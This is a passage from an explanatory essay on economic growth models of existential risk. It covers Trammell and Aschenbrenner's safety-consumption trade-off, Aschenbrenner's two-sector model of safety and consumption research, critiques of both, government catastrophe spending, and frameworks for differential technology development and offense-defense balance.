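If γ is above one, welfare is bounded, so v is too. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, and cumulative risk X is finite. If γ equals one, v grows linearly and the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is just slow enough to make X infinite. If γ is below one, the value of the future grows as fast as $C^{1-\gamma}$ and the hazard rate settles at a constant level. With γ at one half and the simulation's other settings, that level is 0.5% a year, and civilisation lasts 200 years on average. People in that world could afford much more safety, but they always prefer to spend the money on consumption.

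Survival also requires growth to stay fast enough. With γ at 1.5 and the simulation's α and β, survival is possible if technology grows as the sixth power of time but not if it grows as the fourth. In the slower case, the world keeps getting safer forever, but too slowly for X to stay finite.

### The simulated path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner run the model with the growth, discount and hazard rates given earlier. If the first year of the simulation stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now. Their equations give roughly the following path.

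| Years from now | Potential consumption given up for safety | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | none | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 125 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 325 | 97% | 17 | 0.045% |

The ten-year leap forward described earlier raises the 65% chance of survival only because it skips ten years of danger. It doesn't change what the planner does at any given level of technology. A longer period of faster growth can do more, because the prospect of a richer future raises v and gives the planner a reason to start cutting x sooner.

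The hazard rate takes 125 years to return to today's level, and more than half of the remaining cumulative risk comes after that. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate before the peak, but lowers it by only about 13% long after the peak. People 125 years from now are three and a half times as rich as today, but they have given up 71% of what they could have had. Voters might not accept such a large sacrifice, even while their incomes rise.

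More patience has a similar effect to more wealth, because a planner who discounts the future less also values it more. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameter values, patience has a considerably larger effect than wealth, although they describe the two effects as comparable in scale. Halving the discount rate eventually lowers the hazard rate by 43%. A given percentage change in wealth matters more than the same percentage change in the discount rate only if γ is above three.

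### Does the value of life keep rising?

Economists estimate what people will pay for safety by calculating the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The wealth argument holds only if this value rises faster than income. *The Value of a Statistical Life* uses standard theory to derive a stronger prediction, that a 1% rise in income should tend to raise this value by more than γ%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a 1% rise in today's consumption raises the value of a year of life by about 1.75%.

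The evidence is mixed. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* cites estimates by Costa and Kahn that the value of a statistical life rose faster than consumption for young American men between 1940 and 1980. But it also cites Viscusi and Aldy, who estimate that the value rises only 0.5 to 0.6% for each 1% rise in consumption. If they are right, then as people grow richer they are willing to give up a smaller share of their consumption for the same reduction in risk, contrary to the wealth argument. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with the macroeconomic studies behind Trammell and Aschenbrenner's γ of 1.5.

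Trammell, who co-authored the growth model, suspects that part of the trouble is its assumption of a fixed link between consumption and welfare, because new products change what money can buy. He argues that a typical person would be worse off with unlimited quantities of the goods on sale in London in 1500 than with large enough quantities of those on sale in 2025. If inventors keep finding new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable even as people grow richer. We can infer γ for this year's products from someone's attitude to financial risk this year, but we can infer little about how welfare changes over a century. Trammell concludes that growth has tended to increase concern for safety but need not always do so, and that new goods could even lower the value of a statistical life.

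Things other than wealth may also have made people more careful. *The rising premium of life part 2*, a forum essay, reports weak evidence that middle-income countries today value life more than rich countries did when they had the same income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite a historian's finding that 300 years ago the idea of human-caused extinction barely existed, so nobody, however rich, could have paid to prevent it. To the extent that concern for safety spreads through knowledge and culture, either it or the economy can grow without the other.

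Health spending fits the wealth argument better. Jones notes in a short research summary, also called *Life and Growth*, that health has taken a rising share of national income in every OECD country with data. But a patient who pays for an operation gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global pandemic also protects everyone else, so it has a reason to wait for others to pay.

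### Thorstad on the time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out David Thorstad's case against this belief. In Thorstad's simple model, every century is equally valuable and equally risky. If the risk is 20% a century for ever, the expected future is worth four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone adds only half a century, because the risk returns to 20% in the next. Preventing a catastrophe now has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer. Thorstad's threshold is fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk of less than 1% a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated path would meet this threshold, since its hazard rate falls below 1% a century after about seven centuries.

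Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but rejects it. His main objection is that consumption drives the hazard rate in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, while the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with the ability to make and distribute biological materials, regardless of how much households consume. A society could therefore become less safe even if its consumption stopped growing.

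Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their later model is robust to this criticism. In that model, technology raises the hazard rate directly, through $A^{\alpha}$, and the planner can respond by restricting how people use it. This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but the answer depends entirely on the assumption that β is greater than α. If β equals α, the chance of survival is zero, even when γ is 1.5 and the planner makes no mistakes. Thorstad also doubts that more effort will always be enough to contain the risks. His example is asteroid deflection, which would protect against natural impacts but would probably also have mining and military uses that could make impacts more likely.

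The only figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer for β comes from estimates by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who believe that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years could cut the risk of catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75%. That is a 5% reduction in risk for about 0.06% of the world's consumption, which implies a β of about 87. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude only that safety spending has diminishing returns somewhere, and they use a β of two in the simulation. The estimated effect of spending the first 0.06% is very weak evidence of what a society would get for giving up 71%.

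With a β of two, the best policy is to spend nothing on existential safety for another 25 years, but if β were above four or five at the present margin, the planner would already be spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it "potentially unappealing" that the hazard rate in their model rises only while the planner spends nothing. In an appendix, they change the hazard function so that safety spending starts earlier and grows alongside the danger, which seems closer to the history of the past century.

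### What governments actually spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States spends far less on preventing catastrophes than its own rules for public spending would justify. They define a catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least five billion people, and put the risk of one in the next decade at 1.85%, based mostly on Toby Ord's estimates. Their $400 billion package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety.

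They assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount by 7% a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion. Under what they consider more reasonable assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. They don't count foreign lives or the long-run future of humanity.

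The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, not a measurement. A package that passes on average could also include measures that fail. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which put the total risk of extinction at 0.01% by 2030 and 1% by 2100. No package could reduce a near-term risk of 0.01% by 0.1 percentage points. But a disaster can kill five billion people without causing extinction, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented pandemics like COVID-19.

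Actual spending is small by comparison. Shulman and Thornley report about $3 billion of American spending on biosecurity in 2019, much of it unsuited to the worst threats, and less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI. Both figures are several years old, and AI companies have grown enormously since. The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* still describes global efforts on AI safety as insufficient. Budgets also leave out part of what society gives up for safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, because consumers also lose something when regulations keep risky products off the market.

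Lack of money does not explain the gap, since Shulman and Thornley base their test on what Americans are already willing to pay, at today's incomes, to avoid a risk of death. They blame the gap on how hard such disasters are to imagine, and on the fact that anyone who campaigns for safety bears much of the cost but gets a tiny share of the benefit. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, finds that American cost-benefit analysis has largely neglected catastrophic risks, mainly for procedural reasons. Higher incomes would not obviously fix any of these problems. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the Kuznets curve can fail if people do not coordinate, or if the values of AI systems become fixed before society turns to safety.

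How much this damages the wealth argument depends on the kind of failure. If governments always act as if the future were worth a tenth of its value to the planner, and the simulation's other settings stay the same, the hazard rate peaks a little over a century from now at about 0.9% a year, and the chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 10%. Governments still buy more safety as they grow richer, though, and a leap forward in technology still helps. If governments never respond to rising danger, x stays at one, the hazard rate rises for ever, and faster growth only brings the catastrophe closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failure can overturn their result, but claim that it would have to be severe and lasting.

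### Growth that adds little danger

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* draws a different conclusion from the same family of models. If a rich society would accept slower growth for a better chance of survival, then safety may already deserve more weight than growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition also supports this once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety, because a further 1% of consumption is then worth no more than the safety lost to get it.

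How much growth reduces risk depends on the kind of growth. A cheaper building method or a better crop variety, for example, may raise potential consumption without adding any hazard. Before the peak, such growth leaves the hazard rate unchanged and brings the turning point closer. Long after the peak, doubling potential consumption this way lowers the hazard rate by about 24%, compared with 13% when the doubling comes from technology that carries the usual danger. The extra wealth also reduces existential risk only if it reaches countries that control dangerous technologies or can pay to contain them.

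Trammell and Aschenbrenner support faster growth, but that support does not extend to subsidies for a risky technology that nobody would otherwise have invented, or for one that arrives early when protective technologies do not.

Growth is also an indirect way to buy safety. If Shulman and Thornley are right, the world could cut the risk by about 5% for 0.06% of its consumption. In the simulation, the wealth effect would take 14 years to achieve the same cut, even after the peak, because it would require technology to advance by about 32%.

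In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", so this is not an argument against regulating risky uses of technology. A government that grew richer but refused to regulate would lose that benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper does not support the view that x should never fall far below one, which they say might be read into the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. They favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA could easily meet that standard, even though it would slow some research.

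## A growth model with separate consumption and safety technologies

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can spend resources on safety but cannot develop new safety technology, so the model omits the half of Bostrom's proposal about bringing protective inventions forward. Aschenbrenner's original 2019 model included such inventions. Its scientists work either on consumption technology, which raises output but adds risk, or on safety technology, which lowers risk. Aschenbrenner wrote that the model "formalizes the idea" of differential technological development, because the danger depends on how fast one kind of technology grows relative to the other.

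### Four jobs and one hazard rate

Everyone in the model has one of four jobs. Workers make either consumption goods or safety goods, and scientists look for ideas that make one group of workers or the other more productive. Safety goods include pollution controls, protective equipment in laboratories and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Society chooses how many people become scientists, how to divide the scientists between the two sectors, and how to divide the workers.

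Let A be the stock of consumption ideas and B the stock of safety ideas. If output is proportional to ideas, total consumption C and total safety output H are

$$C = A\,L_C, \qquad H = B\,L_H,$$

where $L_C$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of workers. (Aschenbrenner puts an exponent on A and B. Setting it to one keeps the arithmetic simple.) New ideas come from Jones's idea production function, applied to each sector separately:

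$$\dot A = S_A^{\lambda}A^{\phi}, \qquad \dot B = S_B^{\lambda}B^{\phi},$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the numbers of scientists. The exponents λ and φ are the same in both sectors. The hazard rate is then a constant times C to the power ε (epsilon), times H to the power −β:

$$\delta = \bar\delta\, C^{\varepsilon} H^{-\beta}.$$

A 1% increase in consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and a 1% increase in safety output lowers it by about β%. The previous section used β for a different quantity, which described the effect of cutting consumption.

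Aschenbrenner adapted the model from a richer one in Jones's *Life and Growth*, where lifesaving goods reduce each person's chance of dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* points out that growth in Jones's version does no harm in itself and only competes with safety for researchers. In Aschenbrenner's version, consumption increases risk. He also makes risk depend on total amounts instead of amounts per person, since the climate responds to total emissions and the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes depends on the total amount of hazardous biotechnology.

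### Balance and scale

The hazard rate can be split into two parts:

$$\delta = \bar\delta \left(\frac{C}{H}\right)^{\beta} C^{\,\varepsilon-\beta}.$$

The ratio C/H measures the balance between consumption and safety, which Bostrom wants to change. The other part, $C^{\varepsilon-\beta}$, is the scale effect of risk, meaning how the hazard rate changes when consumption and safety grow in the same proportion. If ε is larger than β, doubling both raises the hazard rate. Aschenbrenner describes ε − β as, in a sense, the fragility of the world.

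For his simulation he sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3. With the division of workers fixed, these values give the following results.

| Change in technology | Change in the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 10% more of both | +1.0% |
| 10% more safety technology only | −2.8% |
| 10% more consumption technology only | +3.9% |
| 10% more consumption technology, 13.6% more safety technology | none |

The last row follows from the general rule that the hazard rate falls only if safety output grows more than ε/β times as fast as consumption. Here that ratio is four thirds, so safety output has to grow a third faster than consumption to keep the hazard rate constant. If the two exponents were swapped, safety output could grow a quarter more slowly than consumption without the hazard rate rising. A policy of favouring protection can therefore be too weak or unnecessary, depending on ε and β.

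Economists had mostly avoided the question. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, for example, studied a fixed set of possible catastrophes, each of which society can avert by giving up a constant share of its consumption. In Aschenbrenner's terms, this amounts to assuming that ε equals β, so the size of the economy does not affect the risk.

### Fixed shares of research

If society never changes how it divides its people, A and B grow at the same percentage rate in the long run, λn/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. Even if safety has only 1% of the scientists, and so produces fewer ideas, its stock of ideas ends up growing just as fast.

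If λ and φ are both one half and the population grows by 1% a year, both stocks of ideas grow by 1% a year and total output in each sector grows by 2%. The hazard rate then changes by 2% times (ε − β) a year. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1%, ε is 0.3 and β is 0.4, it falls by 0.2% of its value each year, the cumulative risk X is 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61%. With Aschenbrenner's values, the hazard rate rises by 0.2% of its value each year, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

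A single transfer of scientists to safety research does not change that conclusion. If safety's share of scientists went from 1% to 2% and stayed there, B would eventually be twice as high as it would otherwise have been, and the hazard rate about 19% lower. But if the hazard rate rises by 0.2% a year, that reduction is cancelled in roughly a century. When ε exceeds β, one round of differential technological development only postpones the danger. Ending it requires safety's share of scientists to keep rising.

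### A planner who keeps shifting people

Aschenbrenner's planner does keep raising the share, because safety becomes worth more relative to consumption as people grow richer. The rule for dividing workers shows how. Let V be the value of the whole future, measured in years of current consumption. The planner sets

$$\frac{L_H}{L_C} = \frac{\beta\,\delta V}{1-\varepsilon\,\delta V}.$$

The numerator is the gain in safety from a proportional increase in H. The denominator is the gain from a proportional increase in C, minus the harm from the danger it adds. If a year of life is worth four years' consumption, the discount rate is 2% and the hazard rate is 0.1%, then V is about 190 years' consumption and the planner puts about 6% of workers in safety. This share rises with V and approaches 100% as εδV approaches one, the point beyond which extra consumption would do more harm than good. The planner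 allocates scientists by a similar rule.

With γ at 1.5 and the growth assumptions above, safety output per person grows by 1% a year in the long run, while consumption per person grows by only 0.22%. The fraction of scientists who work on consumption halves about every 180 years. Their number still increases because the population grows faster than their share shrinks, as Aschenbrenner explained in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum thread where he announced the draft. The hazard rate falls by 0.11% a year, so it takes over 600 years to halve, but this is fast enough to keep X finite.

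The table sets out the possible outcomes, leaving aside a few borderline cases.

| | ε below β | ε moderately above β | ε far above β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard rises without limit, catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
| Planner, γ of one or less | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard settles at a constant level, catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |
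| Planner, γ above one | Hazard falls to zero, survival possible | Hazard rises, then falls to zero, survival possible | Catastrophe certain |

The allocation of research therefore determines the outcome only in the middle column. In the left column, growth makes the world safe as long as safety research gets some fixed share of the effort, and in the right column, no allocation is enough to make it safe.

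Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case with γ above one, starting from a present in which about 95% of workers make consumption goods. The chance of long-run survival is 19.3%. The planner first moves workers into safety and moves scientists only later, so the best policy in the simulation begins by producing more of the protection people already know how to make. Doubling population growth to 2% a year for 30 years raises the chance of survival to 20.8%. A 40-year boom followed by a 40-year standstill, which leaves the population where it would have been anyway, lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

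Both experiments speed up the two sectors together, so neither tests differential technological development, which in this model means giving safety a larger share of the scientists. Aschenbrenner compared faster growth with greater patience but did not calculate the effect of increasing B. In the forum thread, Trammell, who supervised the work, suggested that somebody calculate it and compare it with the effect of better international coordination.

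### When research cannot keep up

The boundary between "moderately above" and "far above" has a simple derivation. Suppose nobody's consumption ever rises again, and all further progress goes into safety. Total consumption still grows at the rate of population, n. Let R be the percentage growth in output per person that research delivers for each 1% of population growth, which is λ/(1 − φ) when output is proportional to ideas. Total safety output can then grow at (1 + R)n at most. The hazard rate falls only if

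$$\beta(1+R) > \varepsilon.$$

If this condition fails, the danger grows even when nearly everyone works on safety. Society can then contain it only by letting consumption per person shrink forever, until life is worse than death. When β is 0.3 and R is 1, ε has to stay below 0.6. When R is 0.5, the limit is 0.45, not far above Aschenbrenner's illustrative value of 0.4. Differential development can therefore work only if research is productive enough, meaning that new safety ideas are not too hard to find.

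Aschenbrenner adds that stopping population growth would not help, because safety technology would then stop improving. But under his equation for ideas, a constant number of scientists would keep improving it, though at a declining percentage rate. If consumption also stayed constant and λ were one, the hazard rate would fall in proportion to $t^{-\beta R}$, and X would be finite if βR were above one. With β at 0.3, R would have to be above 3.3, which is higher than any estimate he cites. So his conclusion holds for his β, but a world with more effective safety goods could keep X finite by holding its population and consumption constant.

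Trammell reached a related result in a version of the model with a constant population and exogenous productivity growth. There, catastrophe is not inevitable even when ε is far above β, provided γ is not too small. The certainty of catastrophe in the right-hand column depends heavily on the assumption that population grows exponentially forever, which demographers do not forecast.

### Why a scientist does more in a neglected field

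The two-sector model also gives a reason to prefer speeding up safety research over slowing down dangerous research. Suppose 100 scientists work on safety and 9,900 on consumption. Adding one scientist to safety increases the research effort there by 1%. Adding or removing one in consumption changes the effort there by only about 0.01%, so the proportional effect is 99 times as large in safety.

Suppose again that both stocks of ideas grow by 1% a year and that λ is one half. An extra safety scientist raises the flow of safety ideas by 0.5%, which after a year makes B 0.005% higher and the hazard rate 0.0015% lower. An extra consumption scientist makes A about 0.00005% higher and the hazard rate 0.00002% higher over the same period. The safety scientist's effect on the hazard rate is 74 times as large as the consumption scientist's, which is 99 multiplied by β/ε.

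| Share of scientists in safety | Proportional effect of one more, safety against consumption | Effect on the hazard rate, safety against consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

When one scientist moves from consumption to safety research, nearly all the benefit comes from adding a safety scientist rather than from losing a consumption scientist. A funder with a small budget would therefore do far better to hire people into a neglected protective field than to persuade the same number to leave a large, risky one. This applies to the average consumption scientist. The model doesn't distinguish the few whose work is unusually dangerous, and persuading one of them to stop could be worth much more.

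The size of the advantage also depends on the shape of the hazard function. Because H has a constant exponent, a given percentage increase in safety output always brings the same percentage fall in risk, even when safety output starts near zero. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite hazard rate when H is zero. In reality, a field may be tiny because there is little useful to do in it, or because its first researchers accomplish nothing until they have equipment, data and colleagues. The calculation also assumes λ and φ are the same in both sectors. If safety ideas are harder to find than consumption ideas, the ratio shrinks.

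Asked in the thread whether people who care about the distant future should put safety research ahead of growth, Aschenbrenner replied that this could well be right, but that safety spending might have only a temporary effect, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently richer. In his model, the effect of an early safety discovery fades slowly. If B is suddenly 10% higher, later scientists find somewhat fewer new ideas relative to the larger stock. When φ is one half and ideas grow by 1% a year, the lead shrinks by about 0.5% of its size each year, so half of it remains after 139 years. If the hazard rate stayed near 0.1% throughout, the discovery would lower X by nearly 0.006 in total.

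The effect of a one-off advance in consumption technology also fades. The growth that Aschenbrenner had in mind came instead from a permanently larger population.

### The evidence for ε, β and R

Aschenbrenner argues from broad trends that ε is greater than β. Over the past century, world output and technological risk have both grown manyfold. If the share of output devoted to safety has not fallen in that time, then safety has grown at least as fast as consumption while the hazard rate rose. Under the formula, that can happen only if ε exceeds β. He believes the share has increased, since hardly anyone was working to prevent human extinction a century or two ago. But he writes that he has "not been able to find good data on safety spending" as the model defines it, and the hazard rate is also a guess.

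The argument supports a more pessimistic conclusion than he wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a century consumption grew 20-fold, the hazard rate grew tenfold, and safety's share of output rose from 0.01% to 1%. If productivity grew as fast in safety work as elsewhere, safety output grew 2,000-fold. For the formula to fit, $20^{\varepsilon}$ must equal $10 \times 2000^{\beta}$. If β is 0.3, ε is about 1.5, five times β. The more safety's share has grown without stopping the rise in risk, the less effective safety work must be, and the closer the world is to the case where catastrophe is certain.

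Two trends are also not enough to determine two exponents. The numbers in this example fit a β of 0.1 with an ε of about 1.0 just as well as they fit 0.3 and 1.5, but the two pairs imply different estimates of how much safety research accomplishes. Thorstad's objection that technology, not consumption, drives the worst risks applies here too. If much of the rise in risk came from particular inventions such as nuclear weapons, the formula's link between risk and total consumption may be coincidental.

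There is better evidence for R. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 from Jones and Paul Romer. He also cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found sharply diminishing returns to research in many industries, which points to the lower end. Catastrophe is certain if ε is more than 1.5 times β when R is 0.5, or more than three times β when R is 2. Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". But these estimates of R describe research in the economy as a whole, and he applies them to safety research only because he has no reason to think it is different.

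Aschenbrenner nonetheless concentrates on the middle case, partly because he thinks it is the most likely and partly because no intervention can affect long-run survival in the hopeless case. The second reason does not make the middle case more probable, and it carries less weight for someone who would value an extra ten thousand years even if the end were certain. A reader raised this objection in the thread, and Aschenbrenner agreed that it deserved more thought.

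The present size of the safety sector is just as uncertain. The simulation puts about 5% of workers in it. In a later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent roughly $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, about one part in a million of world output. They think the relevant figure is much higher, because many measures that prevent smaller disasters also reduce existential risk. If scientists are divided between the sectors in the same proportion as spending, one more safety scientist counts for 19 times as much as one more consumption scientist under the 5% figure, and nearly a million times as much under Ord's. The values used in all the examples, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, do not come from data. Aschenbrenner chose them as reasonable values for illustration and reports that other values give similar paths.

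### Holness-Tofts and Snodin's critique

Alex Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin examined the model in three forum posts, with advice from Trammell. Holness-Tofts explained the model, Snodin assessed how far to believe it, and Holness-Tofts then proposed extensions. Neither had a background in economics, and they knew of a few minor errors in the draft. Snodin concluded that the results about ε and β should move a reader's opinion "a bit, but not much", because equally reasonable assumptions can reverse them.

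Criticism of the model focuses on its hazard function. Snodin points out that ε and β may change as technology changes. Today's safety measures might be so weak that ε is far above β, while future ones, perhaps aided by mature AI, might be powerful enough to push β above ε. In that case, someone who measured both exponents perfectly today and treated them as constants would wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable.

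Society can also change ε on purpose. Some consumption goods are much safer than others, so a country can reduce the danger and keep its standard of living by, for example, moving from coal to cleaner energy. In the model, every consumption good carries the same risk, so a better mattress and a cheaper way to make pathogens both count as consumption technology, in proportion to what they add to output. Yet much of the practical argument for differential technological development is about choosing between consumption technologies. In Snodin's view, one of the strongest objections is that the model can't represent which technologies arrive in which order, how dangerous they turn out to be or how sturdy institutions are, and the actual path of risk will depend on all of these.

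Holness-Tofts suggested giving AI, synthetic biology and other fields their own values of ε and β. He also proposed two ways to connect the sectors. In one, a fraction of consumption research produces safety ideas as a by-product. If all safety ideas arose this way and B grew at the same rate as A, the sign of ε − β alone would determine whether an advance made the world safer. In the other, nobody can develop a safety technology until the corresponding consumption technology exists, so B can never exceed A. Once safety research had caught up, hiring more safety scientists would achieve nothing until the next risky discovery. The calculation for neglected fields assumes that neither connection exists, so it is most reliable for general-purpose protection, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, which can be developed before a specific threat appears.

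Snodin also defended the model against the objection that slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up. He replied that slower growth in the model slows both sectors equally, so it gives safety no relative advantage. That is true of the model, but it does not address the view that the two kinds of research respond differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. In the equations, this would mean a higher λ for consumption research than for safety research. Doubling the number of scientists in both fields would then speed up consumption research more. Snodin accepts that the model is of little use to anyone who is sure of this.

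Carl Shulman made a broader criticism in a comment on the series. He wrote that Aschenbrenner, by letting one planner decide for the world, was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A global planner would have no nuclear arsenals and would spend nothing on exploding nuclear bombs in a war. Such weapons do not fit naturally into the two-sector model, because they do not raise anyone's consumption and the country that builds them may regard them as safety goods. Holness-Tofts and Snodin treat the planner's results as a best case for coordination, which seems right.

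Both critics still thought the work worthwhile. One lesson they consider robust is that a few simple assumptions can lead to a dangerous period followed by a safer one, without a long list of predictions about future inventions.

### From safety technology to a single policy variable

Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper kept the two sectors. When he rewrote it with Trammell, they replaced B, H and the scientists with the policy variable x. This made the model easier to solve and generalise, and growth no longer depends on an ever larger population. It also let them answer Thorstad's objection, which matters most for inventions that are dangerous in small numbers. As a commenter in the announcement thread noted, once people know how to build a certain kind of AI, it may make little difference whether there is one copy or a hundred.

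The later model is much less useful for deciding which technology to speed up. In the two-sector model, one can raise B by 10% while holding A fixed and calculate that the hazard rate falls by 2.8%. The later model has no B, so the early arrival of a better vaccine could enter only as an unexplained change in the hazard function.

The best-known results of this research, including those on the value of faster growth, come from a model that cannot represent Bostrom's proposal, and the model that does represent it depends on exponents nobody has measured. The later model is therefore not evidence against differential technological development.

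### What a user of the model has to supply

Even with separate consumption and safety sectors, someone still has to decide where each technology belongs. For example, an improvement in DNA synthesis might raise consumption output by 1% and, because vaccine makers also use it, raise safety output by k%. If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the hazard rate changes by about (0.4 − 0.3k)%.

| k | Change in the hazard rate | Advice |
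|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4% | delay |
| 1 | +0.1% | delay |
| 1.33 | none | indifferent |
| 2 | −0.2% | accelerate |

Two biologists who accept every equation in the model can therefore give opposite advice if one believes that k is one and the other that it is two. Even if they agree on k, they can disagree about ε and β. If ε were 0.3 and β were 0.4, an advance that added 1% to each sector would lower the hazard rate instead of raising it, and the advice in the second row would change from delay to accelerate. The model makes such disagreements precise, but settling them takes evidence about vaccines, pathogens and the people who might use them, which the growth data don't contain.

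## Which real technologies are dangerous and which protective

Placing a real technology in a model's safety or consumption sector requires knowing what people will do with it, which other technologies it will speed up, and when those would otherwise have arrived. A better seat belt is easy to place, but a cheaper DNA synthesiser is much harder, because its effect on the hazard rate depends on who buys it and on what vaccine makers and pathogen designers could do without it.

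### Four categories

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) sorts technologies by their effect on a specific risk. Some increase the risk, and others reduce it in one of three ways. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, defines the three ways in a separate chapter of the same name, which also supplies most of the examples here.

| Category | Effect on the risk | Example |
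|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Adds to the danger from accidents or misuse | Experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a fossil fuel power station |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

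The line between safety and defensive technologies is blurry, since a seat belt is arguably a change to the car, but that matters little for the growth models. Substitutes matter more because they fit neither of Aschenbrenner's sectors. Solar power adds to output, like a consumption technology, and can also reduce risk, but only if people use it instead of coal. Substitutes also have risks of their own. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a review of energy innovations, lists twelve trade-offs between risks for solar power and twelve for electric cars.

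A safety technology can also arrive too late to be effective. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that block unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks, adoption lagged for years, and officers may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often achieve little if engineers add them after a technology is established.

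Sandbrink and colleagues offer the categories as one way to generate policy options, which governments should then assess more broadly. Their journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the categories under a new name.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a simpler test in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. His update, *d/acc* (2025), again argues for accelerating technology while favouring whatever helps people defend themselves over whatever helps them cause harm. He applies this to physical security, disease, computer security and false information.

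The test works best where an attacker faces a defender. It is less useful for carbon capture, which protects people from an unintended side effect. Buterin also wants defence to be decentralised and democratic, so he cares about who controls a protective technology as well as how much risk it removes. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, but Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, expects surveillance to increase risk by default, because it is also a tool of tyranny.

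*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive acceleration, because defence would have to work in every relevant domain. If there were five such domains and defence had an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each, it would have only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. Buterin told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the strategy doesn't fail just because attackers have the advantage in one domain. That is reasonable for online fraud, where a successful attack does limited damage, but not for engineered pandemics, where a single attack could be catastrophic. He was also wary of military technology, even for defence, because an engineer who joins the field to help one country in one war can't control how people use the work in the next.

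### How the balance changes with investment

Buterin's test depends on our being able to tell whether a technology favours offence or defence. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. They were answering critics who said that the concept had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it.

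Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this ratio need not stay the same as both sides invest more. In one of their models, a piece of software has N undiscovered flaws. Attackers spend effort A looking for them, defenders spend D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed. The expected number of usable flaws, for efforts up to N, is

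$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}.$$

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws defenders miss | Usable flaws for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

A search tool that makes both sides equally better at finding flaws therefore favours attackers until each side can find half of them, and favours defenders after that. Two engineers who agree on what the tool does can still classify it differently if they disagree about how many flaws remain. The scale effect of risk, ε − β, is constant in Aschenbrenner's model, but the corresponding quantity here changes sign halfway down the table.

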